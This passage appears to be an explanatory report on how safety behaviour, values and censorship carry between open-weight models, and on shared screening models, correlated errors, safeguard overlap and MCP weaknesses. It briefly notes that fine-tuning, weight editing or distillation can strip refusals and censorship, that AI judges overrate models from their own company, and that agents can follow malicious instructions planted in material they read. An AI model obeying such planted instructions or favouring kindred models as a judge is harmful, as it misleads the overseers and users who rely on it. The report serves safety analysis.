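Câmara's list doesn't include refusals, which later training often changes. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) suggests this is because a model's answers to harmful requests resemble one another far more than its answers to ordinary requests do. A model can learn such a stock reply within about 100 training steps, and may lose it as quickly.

Builders who fine-tune a model can weaken its refusals by accident. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models on harmless material in nine languages. After training in Portuguese, one Gemma model complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. The smallest Qwen model complied with fewer harmful requests in most languages, though perhaps only because the training had damaged the model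 overall. Scores for general ability did not show which models had become less safe, so a builder who checks only that a model still does its job could miss the change.

In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) examined models that other developers had already published. Eight relatives of Meta's safety-trained Llama 3.2 1B scored an average of 4.9 points lower than it on safety. One of the eight was the original pretrained model, which had never had that safety training. The other seven scored about 3.1 points lower on average, though one of them scored higher than Meta's safety-trained model. A smaller Qwen group showed no average loss. These averages do not describe a typical descendant, because Han and Takahashi picked the models by hand and included some that their makers had deliberately weakened.

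Models built on the same release can also share a safety fix. Han and Takahashi calculated a small set of added weights once, from Meta's safety-trained version, and attached it to the other Llama models without retraining them. Safety scores rose by about 8.5 points on average, more than the models had lost. In the Qwen group, safety gains came with a larger increase in refusals of harmless requests and a larger drop in general ability than in the Llama group.

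Builders therefore need to repeat the safety tests after their own training. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends testing in every language the product will support and having a native speaker read some of the answers, because an automated judge may misread a fine-tuned model's style.

Whoever does the last round of post-training may matter more for refusals than whoever did the pretraining. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models, including these three:

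| Model | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 11.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 29.7% | 0.3% |

DeepSeek made its 7-billion-parameter R1 by training a Qwen 2.5 model on answers from the full R1. The smaller R1 and Qwen 2.5 therefore come from the same family, yet they respond to harmful requests very differently. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal habits were steadier within a developer's line of models than between developers, but they had too few generations for the difference to be statistically significant.

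### Values and censorship

A model's values can be harder to change. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines reward models, which score answers during post-training and so determine which answers become more likely. Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning a language model on pairs of answers that people have ranked.

The researchers asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and compared the scores for different words. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about freedom and achievement, while those built on Gemma favoured words about love and relationships. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already showed the same difference.

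Christian and colleagues then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data. The gap between the two narrowed early in training and then levelled off. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 ranked pairs, and a similar gap between Qwen and the other two remained even after that much training. Two labs that collect their own rankings but start from the same model may therefore produce models with more similar values than they intended. However, the tests relied mainly on one-word answers, so they do not show how differently finished chatbots would behave.

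Political censorship in Chinese models shows that the version a builder starts from also matters. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the internal activity of Qwen 2.5 before and after Alibaba's post-training. The two versions differed sharply on topics sensitive in China, while a similar pair of Llama models did not. This suggests the censorship came from post-training, so a company that starts from the pretrained version might avoid much of it.

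A company that starts from the finished version of DeepSeek-R1 can remove some of its censorship. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes this censorship as a substantial but partly editable feature of the model. Independent groups have reduced it by fine-tuning the model or editing its weights, while largely preserving its benchmark scores.

Builders can also copy a model's abilities without using its weights, by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the AI company CTGT distilled DeepSeek V4 Flash and that the new model did not keep DeepSeek's political censorship. CTGT tested only one pair of models, sells distilled models, and did not check whether other safeguards carried over. However, the earlier *Information Suppression in Large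 Language Models* (2025) cites a study that found much more censorship in Qwen models distilled from R1 than the paper's own audit found in the full R1.

Developers can easily miss traits that their models inherit from an open release. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An American company that tested it only in English would have seen little of the censorship.

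### Poor records of a model's ancestry

Builders often lack the records they need to find such traits. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face. About 75% had some safety-specific documentation. But developers rarely disclosed in any standard way whether they had trained on another model's answers or used another model to rate their own model's answers, so a builder often cannot tell where a model's refusals came from.

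Customers may not even know which model a product is built on. In March 2026, after users noticed references to Kimi, the coding company Cursor confirmed that it had built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the Kimi base, which means Cursor's own training used about three times as much. This gave Cursor far more scope to change the model than Harvey had with K3, but the figure does not show whether Cursor tested or replaced Moonshot's safeguards.

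### Safety tools that labs release

Labs also release screening models, which read a request or an answer and flag harmful content. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, note that most closed models reached through an API come with some screening built in. Developers who run open models have to add it themselves.

| Screening model | First release | Harms it looks for |
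|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Meta, December 2023 | Six categories at first; later versions follow a list from the industry group MLCommons |
| ShieldGemma | Google, July 2024 | Sexual content, dangerous content, hate speech and harassment |
| Qwen3Guard | Alibaba, September 2025 | A longer list that includes politically sensitive topics, with a "controversial" rating between safe and unsafe |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | OpenAI, October 2025 | Whatever the user's own written policy prohibits |

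Rival developers have more often built their own screening models than adopted these tools unchanged. Google, Alibaba and OpenAI each built one from their own open-weight models. Nvidia instead fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard to recognise the 13 risks on Nvidia's own list. Companies seldom disclose which screening models protect their products, so outsiders can't count how many products depend on each one.

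Companies that use the same screening model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, can write different policies for it, but they will share any errors it makes in applying them. Screening models from different developers can also have a common fault. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) found such a fault in nine models, and its severity appeared to depend on their training data. A company that wants independent protection should therefore check how each model was trained as well as who made it.

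Testing tools have spread more easily between organisations. In 2024 the UK's AISI released Inspect, a framework for writing and running tests, and the independent evaluators METR and Apollo Research adopted it. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which is built on Inspect. Petri uses one AI model to hold many test conversations with another, and a third to score the results. AISI used an early version of Petri to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

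François and colleagues found that open safety tools often duplicate one another and do not work together, which makes them take more work to use. A common framework reduces that work and still lets each lab write its own tests. But if labs run only the framework's ready-made tests, they will all miss the same problems.

### One good safeguard or two weaker ones

Suppose two labs each build a safeguard that misses 5% of harmful requests. Both could instead adopt a released safeguard that misses 3%, or add it to their own. The table shows what happens when someone sends the same harmful request to both labs, assuming all three safeguards fail independently.

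| Chance of a miss | Separate safeguards | One shared safeguard | Shared safeguard plus each lab's own |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a particular lab | 5% | 3% | 0.15% |
| At one lab or both | 9.75% | 3% | 0.29% |
| At both labs | 0.25% | 3% | 0.0075% |

Whether separate safeguards at two labs are better than a shared one depends on how the harm occurs. A shared safeguard is better against a criminal who wants dangerous instructions, since he can try both labs' models and needs only one to fail. Separate safeguards are better for a hospital that uses one lab's model to check the other's, because it is harmed only if both models fail.

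Many harms fall between these cases, because a failure at both labs is worse than a failure at one. With separate safeguards, exactly one lab fails 9.5% of the time and both fail 0.25%. With the shared safeguard, both fail 3% of the time. If a double failure does more than about 3.5 times the damage of a single one, separate safeguards cause less damage on average even though they fail more often.

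Using both kinds of safeguard gives the best result in every row, but each lab then has to maintain its own safeguard, and each safeguard also blocks some harmless requests. If each wrongly blocks 2% of harmless requests independently, the two together block almost 4%. A free safeguard therefore gives a lab some reason to drop its own, which removes the benefit of having two.

The benefit also shrinks if the safeguards tend to miss the same requests. Correlation measures this tendency, from 0 when the misses are independent to 1 when they are identical. At a correlation of 0.3, the chance that both separate safeguards fail rises from 0.25% to about 1.7%. At about 0.58, that chance reaches 3%, and separate safeguards lose their advantage over the shared one.

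*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) proposes measuring overlap in failures across real systems by comparing how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen by chance. If two labs have independent safeguards that each miss 3% of cases, both would fail on the same case 0.09% of the time. If they shared one safeguard, both would fail 3% of the time, about 33 times as often.

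### How similar are different models' mistakes?

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses.

In a larger set of 349 models, agreement on mistakes was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. If this continues, labs' models could become more alike as they improve, whether or not the labs build on one another's releases.

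Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen independently and at random, the figure would have been about 0.3%. Some of that difference is reasonable, because the employers were filling the same kind of job and some applicants were probably unsuitable.

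The results are relevant to tools like Petri, which rely on an AI judge. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. It often overrates models from its own company even more.

These were mostly tests of knowledge, but Bugaud (2026), in *Unpredictable Safety*, found a similar overlap in safety behaviour after giving five open-weight models harmful requests on seven subjects. The choice of model can make a large difference, as Llama 3.3 helped with 16% of requests on average and Mistral Nemo with 57%. But the subject of the request explained more of the variation in the results than the model did (36% compared with 15%). On average, the five models helped with 15% of requests about human trafficking and 86% of requests to design surveillance systems. Even Llama 3.3, the most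 cautious overall, helped with about half of the surveillance requests.

A lab that used a second model to check its first would therefore still have a weak spot on surveillance. It would catch some other failures, since another 24% of the variation came from how particular models responded to particular requests. The five models differed in size as well as origin, and they were not fully independent, because the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 that Bugaud tested is another Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers. Products built on one release probably share more weaknesses than these five models did, because *One Leak Away* (2025) found that fine-tuned models share more weaknesses with their base model than with unrelated ones.

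### Why labs may converge anyway

Each lab might sensibly choose a shared system even when everyone would be better off with separate ones. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that this can happen in hiring. Two firms choose from the same candidates, and each can use either its own staff's ranking or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

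If two firms use the same algorithm to hire, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, though an independent ranking might have put someone better first. Suppose each firm's hire is worth 7.1 on average if both use their own staff to choose, and 7.0 if both use the algorithm. If only one uses the algorithm, its hire is worth 7.5 and the other firm's is worth 6.8. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up slightly worse off, even if the algorithm never breaks down.

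*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; the earlier paper is by Jon Kleinberg) proved that the loss is limited and that the hires are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. The result holds for any number of firms, provided each ranking is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

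Neither proof applies directly to safeguards, because in both, one firm's hire leaves fewer candidates for the other, but a lab that blocks a request takes nothing from its rivals. Labs could still face a similar incentive. In the earlier example, a lab that replaces its own safeguard with the released one cuts its misses from 5% to 3% and saves money. The hospital that relied on two independent models bears most of the harm when both fail, and neither lab has to take that harm into account.

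### Weaknesses in a shared protocol

Companies that use different models can still share weaknesses through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A problem may lie in the specification, in widely reused software, or in the code each developer writes to implement the specification. Mohammed Mehedi Hasan and colleagues scanned 1,899 open-source MCP servers in 2025 and found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them and a weakness specific to MCP in 5.5%. The registration flaws that Bucknall and colleagues describe affected 96.6% of the servers tested.

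If almost every developer gets the same step wrong, the specification probably makes the mistake easy, and its maintainers can help everyone by changing it. But most repairs have to be made one server at a time if only a few percent of developers get the step wrong.

Another weakness comes from the models that use MCP. François and colleagues list, as one major gap in open safety tools, weak defences against malicious instructions in the material that AI agents read. Any protocol that connects agents to outside material would expose them to this problem, but MCP has made such connections common across products from competing labs. A company that switches from one lab's model to another's will keep the same connections, and its new model may be vulnerable to the same instructions.
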